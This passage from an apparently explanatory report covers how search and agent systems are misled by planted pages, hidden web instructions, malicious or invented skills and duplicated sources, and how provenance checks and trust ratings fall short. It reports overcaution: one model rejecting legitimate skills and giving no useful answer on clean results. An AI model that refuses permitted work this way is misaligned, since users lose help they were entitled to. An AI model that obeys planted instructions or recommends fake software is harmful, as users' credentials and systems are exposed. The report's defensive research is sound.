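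Prompting agents to examine and compare sources lowered the rate from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7. The software around the model also affected the rate. Under the default settings of OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, MiniMax and DeepSeek V4 Flash did better than in the basic set-up, but Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse, at 34.1 percent. A company that tests a model in one product can't assume it will be as safe in another.

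### An earlier test with a single bad page

Dong and colleagues had run a similar test, SafeSearch, between September and November 2025. They tested 17 models on 300 cases, adding one unreliable page, written by a language model, to the end of a list of real search results. The cases covered advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation and hidden instructions. A language model then checked each answer for the specific harm the page was meant to cause.

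GPT-4.1 mini did worst, producing the harm in 90.5 percent of cases when it had to answer from one set of results it was given. Its rate fell to 77.8 percent when it could run its own searches, and to 57.4 percent in a "deep research" set-up that plans several rounds of searching. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own searches, still produced the harm in 4.6 percent of cases.

More searching accounted for much of the improvement. When GPT-4.1 mini could stop searching at any point, it tended to stop early, and its rate stayed near 74 percent however many searches it was allowed. When Dong and colleagues forced it to run three, six or nine searches, the rate fell to 50, 44 and 37 percent, presumably because it found more good pages to weigh against the bad one.

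These rates are much higher than SearchGEO's, even though SafeSearch added only one page and put it last. SafeSearch tested older models, and its choice of cases also matters. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, caused the harm when given the bad page and avoided it otherwise. This ensures that every case can cause harm, but it also means that every bad page in the test has already fooled one model. Both tests' rates assume that the bad page reaches the agent, so neither measures how often people get bad advice.

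SafeSearch also examined 8,933 highly ranked results from ordinary searches on typical user questions and found that 380 (4.3 percent) came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. Most of these pages are probably just poor quality and not designed to mislead an agent, so multiplying 4.3 percent by the rates above would not give a real-world rate.

Of the five risks, misinformation was the hardest for the agents to handle, and hidden instructions were among the easiest. Reminding the agents that some sites might be unreliable did little to reduce the harm. Screening the results with GPT-4.1 mini beforehand cut the harm by about half, although it caught only 44 percent of the bad pages. The model could therefore recognize many unreliable pages when it was only screening them, but it often relied on such pages when answering questions.

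### Recommending software that doesn't exist

An agent can learn new tasks, such as sorting an inbox or booking flights, from a "skill", a folder of written instructions that sometimes includes small programs. The agent follows these instructions with its user's access to files and accounts. When an agent recommends a skill, its answer may include the command to install it.

Chen and colleagues tested ten high-stakes requests for OpenClaw skills. When three planted sources promoted a skill the researchers made up, GPT-5.4 mini recommended it all ten times and supplied the install command, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it. In 18 more cases across OpenClaw and two other skill systems, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 made-up skills, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none.

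Claude's caution also made it less helpful. When the search results were clean, it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of the ten cases, and it gave no useful answer in any of the ten. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten well. In four of the scenarios, the researchers replaced the risky action with a harmless one, such as summarizing flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave a useful answer only once.

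GPT-5.4 mini had endorsed almost nothing in the main test. One plausible explanation is that its training covered the established products in finance or health, so it didn't need the planted pages, whereas skills were too new for its training to cover. If so, a model can look robust until someone asks about a subject newer than its training. The samples are very small, and the researchers offer them as a demonstration of how this can happen, not an estimate of how often it does.

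Installing a made-up skill would normally fail, but someone can publish malicious software under the invented name. An episode of OpenSourceMalware's show gives an example from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Someone had exploited a name that AI models invent by publishing a package under it, and the package was still available, with 168,000 downloads, after people reported it.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

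Agents also draw on skill marketplaces and software registries, and can act on their content directly. In the best-known attack, now called ClawHavoc, attackers uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign on February 1, 2026. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koi counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12 percent, and later 824 as the marketplace grew. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published a day after the disclosure, also reported hundreds.

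*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5, other analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that give programs access to paid AI services. Publishing a skill required a single file and an account more than a week old. The attackers had also inflated download counts and ratings, which pushed their skills above legitimate ones in the marketplace.

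Counts like these include many copies. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and found that they mostly came from a few large campaigns. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed the duplicates, which left 193 skills, and could confirm 148 of those as malicious.

Malicious skills are probably much rarer across agent marketplaces as a whole than they were on ClawHub that February. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found more than 3,000 malicious skills among roughly 900,000, about one in 300.

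These skills fit the definition of an inherited moderation failure better than most of the earlier cases. Password-stealing software is illegal nearly everywhere, and a marketplace would have prevented the harm by removing it in time. The reports count listings and downloads but don't show who chose the skills. In many cases, a person may have picked the skill from a catalogue before any agent ran it. Chen and colleagues show that some models would recommend a fake skill, but nobody seems to have measured how many real infections began that way.

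### Who removed them, and how long it took

In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues examined 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026). They ran the suspicious ones in isolation, confirmed that 157 were malicious and reported them. The registries' maintainers removed all 157.

The researchers took this as independent confirmation that they had been right. But Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and judged only 95 malicious, 34 harmless, and the rest risky or unclear. If Yang and colleagues are right, the registries wrongly removed dozens of legitimate skills, perhaps because the maintainers trusted the report without checking it enough. An agent looking for those skills would no longer find them there.

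Both registries mainly index skills that other people host on GitHub, so a skill removed from a registry can stay online unless GitHub or the author deletes it.

Few reports record how long malicious skills stayed available. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the security company Snyk analyzed 3,984 skills and confirmed that 76 were malicious. Several were still live when the analysis came out. A campaign that the security company AIR described on November 26, 2026 provides a longer record. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker had been publishing fake versions of popular skills since July. The original account was gone by November, but 487 public repositories still carried the malware, 413 of which were copies made by GitHub users or bots. One of the skills was still on the marketplace skills.sh,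 where it had passed three security audits.

A skill can also become dangerous after a marketplace has checked it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these clones had 1.7 million downloads, although that number doesn't show how many people received the malicious version.

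Ordinary software packages carry the same risk, sometimes on a much shorter timescale. Microsoft (2026) reported that in July someone published five malicious versions of AsyncAPI packages on npm within about ninety minutes. Many other tools load one of these packages automatically, so a developer or a coding agent could receive it without choosing it. A response within an hour would be fast for a bad forum post but might have been too slow here.

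A skill removed from a marketplace also stays on every computer that has already installed it. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions a skill has written into an agent's memory file may remain even after the user deletes the skill. The agent that noted "heater: recall withdrawn" had a similar problem, except that here an attacker writes the note.

### Warnings on nearly half the marketplace

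Marketplaces moderate skills mostly with automatic scanners. Yang and colleagues tested six of these on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, most of which other researchers had written for such tests. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner never blocked a harmless skill but caught only 7.4 percent of the malicious ones. ClawHub also displays results from two outside scanners, so more than 7.4 percent of malicious skills should get a warning. The two registries that had removed the 157 skills ran no scanner.

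NVIDIA's SkillSpector, one of ClawHub's outside scanners, advised against installing 45.8 percent of the roughly 85,000 skills whose reports Yang and colleagues collected. An agent would lose access to nearly half the marketplace if it followed this advice, but would miss the correct warnings if it ignored it.

The scanner with the best overall balance, which no marketplace in the study used, caught 93.0 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of harmless ones. Because so few skills are malicious, roughly 19 of every 20 warnings would be false on a marketplace with ESET's numbers, where the scanner would flag about 2,800 skills correctly and about 56,500 wrongly. Passing a scan also doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a harmless test skill from AIR got past scanners from Cisco and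 NVIDIA and, by the company's account, reached 26,000 agents.

### How common hidden instructions are

A web page can also contain commands for any AI system that reads it, often where human visitors won't see them. The best measurement of how common these commands are is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), in which Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 commands on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

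Site operators had placed 80.6 percent of these. Another 17.6 percent were in material that other people had supplied to a site, such as job advertisements, and 1.8 percent were in comments and other user posts on only 127 pages. Moderators could therefore have removed at most about a fifth of them.

In a larger collection of 15,387 instructions, Khodayari and colleagues found thousands that were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, or to expose bots, rather than to attack users. About 1,500 were meant to promote something or improve its reputation, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. Instructions also tend to stay up for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already had instructions in that copy.

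In one test, most models ignored instructions hidden in web pages. Researchers gave 13 models 100 such pages to summarize, each in four formats, and the models followed the hidden instruction in about 1.6 percent of the 5,200 runs. The rate was 3.9 percent when the models received a page as plain text, and 8 percent for the smallest models. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that would show a model that the instruction was hidden, much as it removes a forum's warning label. In six runs, the model pointed out the instruction but still followed it.

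Hidden text may be more dangerous when it makes false claims than when it gives commands. In SearchGEO, hidden commands got Gemini 3 Flash to recommend the promoted product in 2.3 percent of cases, while hidden text that only presented false evidence succeeded in 18.2 percent. A filter that looks for phrases that sound like commands would miss such text.

One page in 124,000 is a minimum for other reasons too. The search would have missed unfamiliar wording and many instructions in languages other than English, and the crawl under-represents pages behind a login, including much of social media. The crawl is also more than a year old, and Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis in which malicious instructions increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

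## What provenance checks can and cannot establish

A filter can check where a page's text came from instead of examining its wording. Provenance is the record of where content originated and what happened to it on the way. C2PA (2025), the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, similarly defines it as the facts about the content's history. A good record can show who published something and whether anyone has altered it since. Whether an answer is true is a separate question, and it is mostly what someone asking about a space heater wants to know.

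In an invented example, a dealer with a garage full of the recalled heaters publishes a false statement that the recall is over and signs it digitally. The signature lets anyone confirm that the statement came from the dealer and hasn't been changed, but not that it is true. Meanwhile, a member of the home-repair forum writes under a pseudonym that the recall still stands and that the heater melted a socket last week. Both claims are true, but readers can't tell who the member is or whether anyone has edited the post.

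Knowing who published a claim can nearly settle whether it is true if the publisher has the authority to make it true. For example, if a safety agency has the power to end a recall, a genuine and current notice from that agency is about the best evidence there can be that the recall has ended. No publisher has that authority over a physical event, such as whether a socket melted, so confirming who published the report can't settle the question in the same way.

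### Lists of allowed and blocked sites

The simplest provenance check is a list of allowed or blocked sites that developers give a search tool. OpenAI's *Web search* guide sets a limit of 100 allowed or 100 blocked sites. Anthropic's *Server tools* guide permits either kind of list, but not both in one request.

An allow list of safety agencies and established newspapers would exclude the dealer's statement, but it would also exclude the forum post. OpenAI's sample code for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide allows five medical sites, including PubMed and the World Health Organization, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. This filter is probably sensible for a question about treatment, but it would exclude most accounts of side effects written by patients.

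A block list sacrifices less, but works only against sites someone has already identified. The dealer could register a new address, and nobody had any reason to block Germain's website before he published his hot-dog article there.

A web address identifies a site but not who wrote the content on it. Anthropic's filter includes subdomains, so a developer who allows a heater manufacturer's website also allows a customer forum hosted on one of its subdomains. A developer can block one section of a site in Anthropic's search tool, but the same entry has no effect in the tool that fetches whole pages, which matches only on the domain. Claude could therefore fetch a page from the blocked section if it found the address elsewhere.

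Filters may also let blocked sites through. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported finding blocked sites among the sources in 13 of 213 tests, with other runs giving 5 or 65. Someone else could not reproduce the problem, and it did not recur when the developer repeated the test two or three times. This is weak evidence of a fault, but checking the returned addresses against the blocklist is easy.

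### The Icelandic study

The Icelandic evaluation by Einarsson and colleagues provides the clearest evidence of the drawbacks of restricting sources. The University of Iceland runs Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent service that answers questions about the EU. Ahead of a referendum on August 29, 2026 about whether to resume talks on joining the EU, the researchers compared two ways of producing the service's answers with Google's Gemini models. One used only the service's archive of about 670 articles, written by its contributors between 2011 and 2013. The other used open web search. A model generated 287 questions from material about the referendum debate, and the system answered each one both ways.

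Five reviewers scored 449 of the 574 answers and flagged sources they considered unfit. The reviewers were social science students with a background in European affairs (three master's students, one doctoral student and one undergraduate), although the researchers describe them as domain experts.

| | Archive | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| At least one source flagged | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |
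| **Only answers that addressed the question:** | | |
| Factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Relevant sources | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The two rates of flagged sources aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag an archive article only for being outdated and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, reviewers objected most often to partisan outlets and opinion pieces. The flags are mostly individual judgments, because only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six of those.

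There was a clear trade-off between coverage and trust. The open web nearly always had material on a question, but often from a source that a careful editor would reject. The archive had better sources but nothing on much of the current debate. In 87 percent of the reviews where an archive answer failed to address the question, the answer stated that the material was insufficient. The scoring counts this as a failure, though it may be the right response for a public service before a referendum. The archive had also gone 13 years without an update, so a well-maintained collection would probably have a smaller coverage gap.

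Readers could not have spotted the weak sources from the writing alone. Web answers with a flagged source did not score significantly worse than the others on addressing the question, staying on the subject, avoiding invented claims or reading well in Icelandic. The reviewers, who had also looked at the sources, judged 47 percent of these answers publishable, compared with 81 percent of the others.

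### A preference in a prompt and an enforced filter

The reviewers found all these weak sources even though the model's web-search instructions were to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites, and to prefer a list of nearly 100 trusted sites, from EU institutions to Reuters. To measure the list's effect, Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions again with and without it. Listed sites received 12 percent of citations without the list and 21 percent with it.

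A source preference in a prompt makes the model more likely to use some pages, but it is only part of the text in the context window. The question and the search results also affect which pages the model uses, and a partisan blog may fit the question better than anything on an EU website. An enforced filter is separate software that removes the blog from the results before they reach the model.

Enforcing this list would have removed about four in five citations, including many good ones. The list omits RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, and Vísir, a large mainstream news site. Together they received 157 of the 1,183 citations in the run with the list. Einarsson and colleagues consider it a serious gap that the service never cited RÚV in its original 287 web answers, but strictly enforcing their own list would have prevented it from citing RÚV at all.

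RÚV's absence also shows how unstable a product's choice of sources can be. In the later runs, RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. The model, questions and search tool were unchanged, and the prompt was nearly identical. The main differences were that the model now had to return citations in a structured format and that a few days had passed. A developer therefore can't rely on a test of one set-up to predict which sources another will cite.

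The researchers deliberately left the service's own archive off the list for the test, but they suggest adding it in regular use. This would steer the model towards trusted material without removing other sources, though the model could still choose a blog instead. They are wary of approved lists because whoever maintains them has a great deal of editorial power, which is awkward for a public body.

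### Signed content credentials

An assistant can't use a list of sites to verify a recall notice that someone has copied to an unfamiliar website. Content credentials, the signed records defined in the C2PA standard, are meant to accompany the file itself.

To create a C2PA provenance record, a camera, editing program or publisher's software first records statements about the file, such as who created it and how it was edited. The software then computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if the file did, adds it to the record and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate authority, an organization that checks identities, vouches for the key's owner. Anyone can later use a checking program to recompute the hash, verify the signature and check whether the authority is on C2PA's list of trusted authorities.

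The dealer's false statement would pass all these checks if the dealer had a suitable certificate. C2PA warns that credentials do not show whether the recorded information is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how a record can credit a human with an AI-generated image and still have a valid signature. A signature also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out.

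A signed statement can also become false later. A statement the manufacturer signed in March, saying that no recall was planned, could still pass every check in June, after the recall began. A trusted timestamp would show when the statement existed, but the assistant would still have to look for something newer.

Credentials don't completely settle whether a file has changed, either. The C2PA standard lets the hash leave out certain parts of a file, and a checker can't detect changes there. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) therefore disputes C2PA's claim that any modification invalidates the record. It argues that a sound system would cover every part of the file, including descriptive information that other programs store there.

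The forum post has no credentials, but the assistant can't infer anything from that. Credentials are optional, and screenshots, format conversions and most uploads strip them out, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). C2PA proposes keeping a copy of the credentials elsewhere and retrieving it through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content. Fingerprints can match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person review those matches.

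*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a checking system would have to treat unsigned content as suspicious to deter people from removing credentials. But an assistant that followed this rule would rank a dealer's false claim above a forum member's accurate warning if only the claim was signed.

C2PA first developed the standard mainly for images, video and audio, and text needs special treatment. Its 2025 paper describes storing a text's credentials in a separate file. A newer version of the standard can also put them in the text as invisible characters, in a marked block, or in a web page's code, according to the software library documentation *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Microsoft (2026) uses credentials among other methods to mark AI-generated text in its Office products, partly to meet the EU AI Act's transparency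 rules.

Assistants would have trouble using these provenance checks. They often receive only an extract from a page, which won't match a hash of the whole page, so the search company would have to check the original and pass the result along with the extract. If credentials are stored in invisible characters, software that removes those characters to block hidden instructions would probably remove the credentials too.

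Signing also carries a privacy risk. Masnick (2026) discusses a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software includes those details in the credentials, they could expose her even though she never used AI.

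Credentials are likely to help most with official material that people copy widely. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* began describing a British government trial of them on some of its own content. If a safety agency signed its recall notices, an assistant could confirm that a copy on an unknown website was genuine. Signing would add less on the agency's own website, because the site's security certificate already confirms the address and protects the page in transit.

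### Labels inside an agent

Domain lists and credentials apply to pages before the model uses them. Once a page is in the context window, its text sits next to the user's request and the agent's own notes. Some systems therefore label each piece of text by source and carry the label over to anything the agent derives from it, such as a summary. Before the agent acts, separate software checks whether text with that label may determine the action. A web page might be allowed to influence a product comparison, for example, but not the choice of bank account that receives the payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, includes two systems that track untrusted data, CaMeL and Fides.

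Under such a rule, neither the dealer's statement nor the forum post could make an agent buy a heater without asking the user. The agent could still repeat the dealer's claim to the user, who could then order the heater. The rule also blocks useful actions, such as cancelling an order for the recalled heater in response to the forum member's warning, until the agent has asked the user. If agents have to ask too often, users may start approving everything.

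An easier method is to write the label into the text and let the model weigh it, which makes the label a preference again. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models with 450 tasks in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. Each task had one correct next action, such as exchanging an item for a customer. They added a statement that either supported this action or conflicted with it, such as an instruction to cancel the order. They marked the same statement as trusted in one version and untrusted in the other, and changed nothing else.

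Models only partly discounted claims marked untrusted. They made errors in 6.7 percent of cases with no added statement, 9.5 percent with a conflicting statement marked untrusted, and 12.2 percent when the same statement was marked trusted. Changing the label changed the model's choice in 5.4 percent of cases with a conflicting statement and 1.7 percent of cases with a supporting one.

These rates come from prompts that included a policy stating which sources could determine the action. Without that policy, the error rate for untrusted conflicting statements was 14.9 percent instead of 9.5. Adding the policy cut the error rate of Mistral's model from 20.8 to 2.7 percent, while DeepSeek's got slightly worse. The policy also reduced errors when the conflicting statement was marked trusted, from 15.9 to 12.2 percent, so some of the gain seems to come from more careful answers in general rather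 than better use of the labels.

Untrusted text could also have more influence when better evidence was missing. In one task, the user had authorized two checked bags, but the agent's records contained an old preference for four. The model correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorization, it chose four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it went back to two. This pattern appeared in 2.4 percent of comparisons. A search that misses the official recall notice could leave an assistant in a similar position, with only the dealer's statement as evidence.

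Liao and colleagues built these tasks to contain conflicting evidence, so the percentages don't measure how often agents err in actual use. The models tested are also far behind the best current ones.

Labels did no better in a small test of a more capable model. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item, gave it a record that sometimes had the wrong code, and allowed it to decline to answer. Claude adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 cases when the record was plain, and in 15 of 24 when the record carried a label marking it as unchecked, along with other details and two cautions.

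The label seems to have done more harm when the record was correct. Claude gave the right code in 11 of 12 cases with the plain record but only 3 of 12 with the labelled one. The samples are tiny, and the labelled record differed in several ways, so the word "unchecked" may not have caused the drop. Results also varied between runs. Four days later, Claude adopted the wrong code from the plain record in only 7 of 24 cases.

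In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude a tool that could look up the correct code. Claude used it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. A reliable way to check a claim evidently helped more than a warning that nobody had checked it. But the tool was always right, which made checking unusually easy, and an assistant looking into the melted socket would have no such tool.

### Retrieval logs

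Logs of what an assistant retrieved help investigators work out why it gave a bad answer, but they don't block anything. OpenAI offers developers a list of every web address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. If an assistant wrongly said the heater was safe without citing the dealer, this list could show that it had retrieved the dealer's statement.

A log of the assistant's searches would not show the full text of a page at the time. With Anthropic's search tool, developers must send each page's encrypted text back unchanged to continue a conversation, but they can read only the short passages in the citations. In some set-ups, developers can also leave the search results out of the response, which leaves even less in the log.

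Logging also creates privacy problems, because people's searches can reveal illnesses, debts or legal trouble. Anthropic's *web tools* guide for organizations describes a record of each search that includes the query only if the organization turns that option on. Without the query, an investigator might see that a search happened but not whether it was about the recall.

Even a complete log requires some interpretation. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it. The dealer's statement may have led the assistant to call the heater safe, even though it didn't support that conclusion. To find out whether it did influence the answer, an investigator would have to repeat the question without the page, ideally many times. Wang and colleagues also found few reports of logs with protection against tampering, so in a dispute the other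 side may have to trust the company that kept the log.

A company could solve the problem of missing text by saving every page as the assistant received it. But if a forum's moderators later deleted a dangerous post, the company would have to either erase its evidence or keep a copy of the post.

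## How far ratings of source trust can help

A provenance check can confirm that the dealer wrote the statement about the heater. An assistant that has also retrieved the forum member's warning still has to decide how much to believe each. Source trust is an estimate of how likely a source's statements are to be true. A search system can use it to rank pages before the model gets them, and a model can use it to choose between pages that disagree.

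### Multiplying relevance by reliability

Ordinary retrieval ranks pages by similarity, a number for how closely a page's meaning matches the query. Reliability-weighted ranking multiplies this by a second number, called a prior because the system sets it before considering what the page claims:

*score = similarity × source prior*

In an invented example, someone asks whether a supplement is safe to take with a blood-pressure drug. A forum post about exactly this combination has a similarity of 0.90, and a health agency's general page on the supplement has 0.70. If the forum's prior is 0.5 and the agency's is 0.9, the order reverses:

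- Forum post: 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45
- Agency page: 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63

With these priors, no forum post can outrank the agency page, because even a post with a perfect similarity of 1 would score only 0.50. The agency page would rank above this post until the page's similarity fell below 0.50, and a page with a similarity that low might be about something else. A strong prior can therefore replace a risky answer with an irrelevant one. It also lowers the score of a patient's accurate warning as much as that of a false claim.

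Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the formula on 120 health documents, ten of which contained deliberately false or misleading medical claims. They chose the priors by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. For each of ten queries, the system reranked the 15 most similar documents and kept the top five.

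After the reranking, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48 to 72 percent, but planted documents still filled 14 of the 50 places, down from 16. They became rarer on four queries and more common on two, perhaps because the weighting had pushed out harmless documents that also had low priors.

The gain in relevance is a little odd, because a document counted as relevant if it matched the topic, and a source prior contains no information about topics. The most likely explanation is that the relevant documents in this small collection came mostly from highly rated types of source, which may not be true of the open web. Ten queries are also too few to establish much.

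The planted documents all carried honest labels such as "user-generated," which made them easier to suppress. When the researchers relabelled them as more reputable types of source, the system had more trouble. On the web, a search system has to work out the type of source itself, and it might well assign the prior for established news to a partisan site that looks like a local newspaper.

### Three sources or one

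Chen and colleagues found that agents trust a claim more when several sources agree on it. This is reasonable if the sources got their information independently.

Suppose an assistant initially gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Three websites report the claim, and each is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 3, so three of them raise the odds to 27 to 9, a 75 percent chance. If two of the sites copied the third, only one report counts, and the odds rise to just 3 to 9, a 25 percent chance. An assistant that treats the copies as independent reports would go from doubting the claim to believing it.

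Many real cases fall between these two. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for them: *k* reports with normally distributed errors of equal variance and correlation ρ are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5, and the claim in the example would reach about 37 percent. Counting a shared source only once can therefore discount too much, because when two reporters interview the same witness, one may catch something the other misheard.

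Source ratings don't solve this problem and can make it worse. If three respected newspapers reprint one agency story, each copy starts with a high trust rating, and the copies may fill the top results.

Such copies are common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and matched 18.9 percent to an article from another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and would have missed the matches for many copies. Of 150 matches they examined, 52 were agency stories, 40 were articles shared between papers with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches caused by text that appears on many sites, such as login notices.

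They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had little evidence besides the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted a claim as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
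| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely, but without it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, which anyone with a language model can produce in seconds. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since nothing in the reports distinguished the two. Current models are well ahead of all four and may do better.

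*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models give too much credit to several papers about one medical trial, even when they can tell it is the same trial. Medical reviewers' rule is to link such papers, count the trial once and keep any useful detail each paper adds.

A search system can apply a similar rule before it passes results to the model. Metales and colleagues tested this by planting claims in 15,084 real articles and showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies. Without the filter, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 percent of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9 percent when the copies were plain, 14 percent when another model had reworded them, and 34 percent when the reworded copies also included invented details. Llama 3.2 improved by similar amounts. The filter also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for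 phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

Finding the copies is the difficult part. Comparing the text caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that three models had rewritten. A second test checks whether an article names people, places or organizations that the earlier article lacks, because a reporter who worked separately usually adds some. It caught most of the rewritten articles but only 17 percent of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source. Neither test helps when website operators agree on a falsehood and each write their own story about it.

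### One score for a whole forum

A single prior for a forum can't separate its good posts from its bad ones. Suppose the false heater post has a similarity of 0.90 and the accurate warning about the melted socket has 0.80. They score 0.45 and 0.40 with a forum prior of 0.5, and 0.72 and 0.64 with a prior of 0.8. The false post ranks higher either way because both similarities are multiplied by the same prior. Changing the prior affects only how the two posts rank against pages from other sites.

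Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, point out that rating a whole website treats everything on it as equally good, though a weak site often reprints reliable news agency stories. This approximation is tolerable for a newspaper with one editor and one set of standards, but poor for a site where anyone can post. Lin and colleagues left YouTube, Facebook, Medium, WordPress and eight other sites out of their comparison of ratings because people don't usually consider them news sites.

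A moderator's decision about an individual post can add a lot of information to a trust rating for the whole forum. A forum might have 1,000 posts about heaters, 100 of them false. If its moderators label 60 of the false posts as misleading, along with 18 of the 900 true ones by mistake, a labeled post has a 77 percent chance of being false (60 of 78) and an unlabeled one has a 4 percent chance (40 of 922). With only a rating for the whole forum, both would be given a 10 percent chance of being false.

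A missing label is informative only if the moderators have had time to review the post. A post that went up five minutes ago has no label either, and the best estimate for it is still 10 percent. A useful signal would therefore have to include whether the moderators had reviewed the post, and ideally when.

Votes, disputed replies, later edits and the author's history could also help, but people can manipulate several of these. Attackers on ClawHub inflated their skills' ratings and download counts. A moderator's decision is harder to fake than a vote, but a small forum may have only one moderator, who may be wrong. The search system also needs the platform to supply these signals in a usable form, and Anthropic's search results, for example, have no field for them.

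Another option is to have a language model rate each document's credibility. *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes a system that does this on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper also tests an ideal version that gives every Wikipedia-based document a 10 and every planted falsehood a 1. This version shows the most the method could achieve, because the system is told in advance which documents are false. A model that has to work this out from the text can be misled by a well-written falsehood.

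A trust score for a whole platform ignores the separate reputations that some of its accounts have. Even a model that knows an organization may not recognize its account. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other sources 80 percent of the time when given the organization's name, but 53 percent of the time when given its X handle. The paper warns that someone could exploit the same confusion by choosing a handle that resembles a trusted name.

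### What models already prefer

Models favour some sources over others even without being given trust ratings. Schuster, Gautam and Markert measured this in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) with 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things, such as two dates of birth for one person. They asked 13 open models to choose between the facts in each pair, first without sources and then with a made-up source for each fact, and recorded how far the sources shifted the probability of each answer.

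Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also gave higher rankings to newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition was enough to overturn this ranking. When two social media users each gave the same fact in a separate table, the models preferred it to a government agency's conflicting claim, and the average preference shifted by 34 points. It shifted by 30 points when a single user's table appeared twice, but by only 6 when one table named both users as its sources. The models were responding mostly to the repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it. In the tests by Metales and colleagues, however, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three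 copies came from one outlet.

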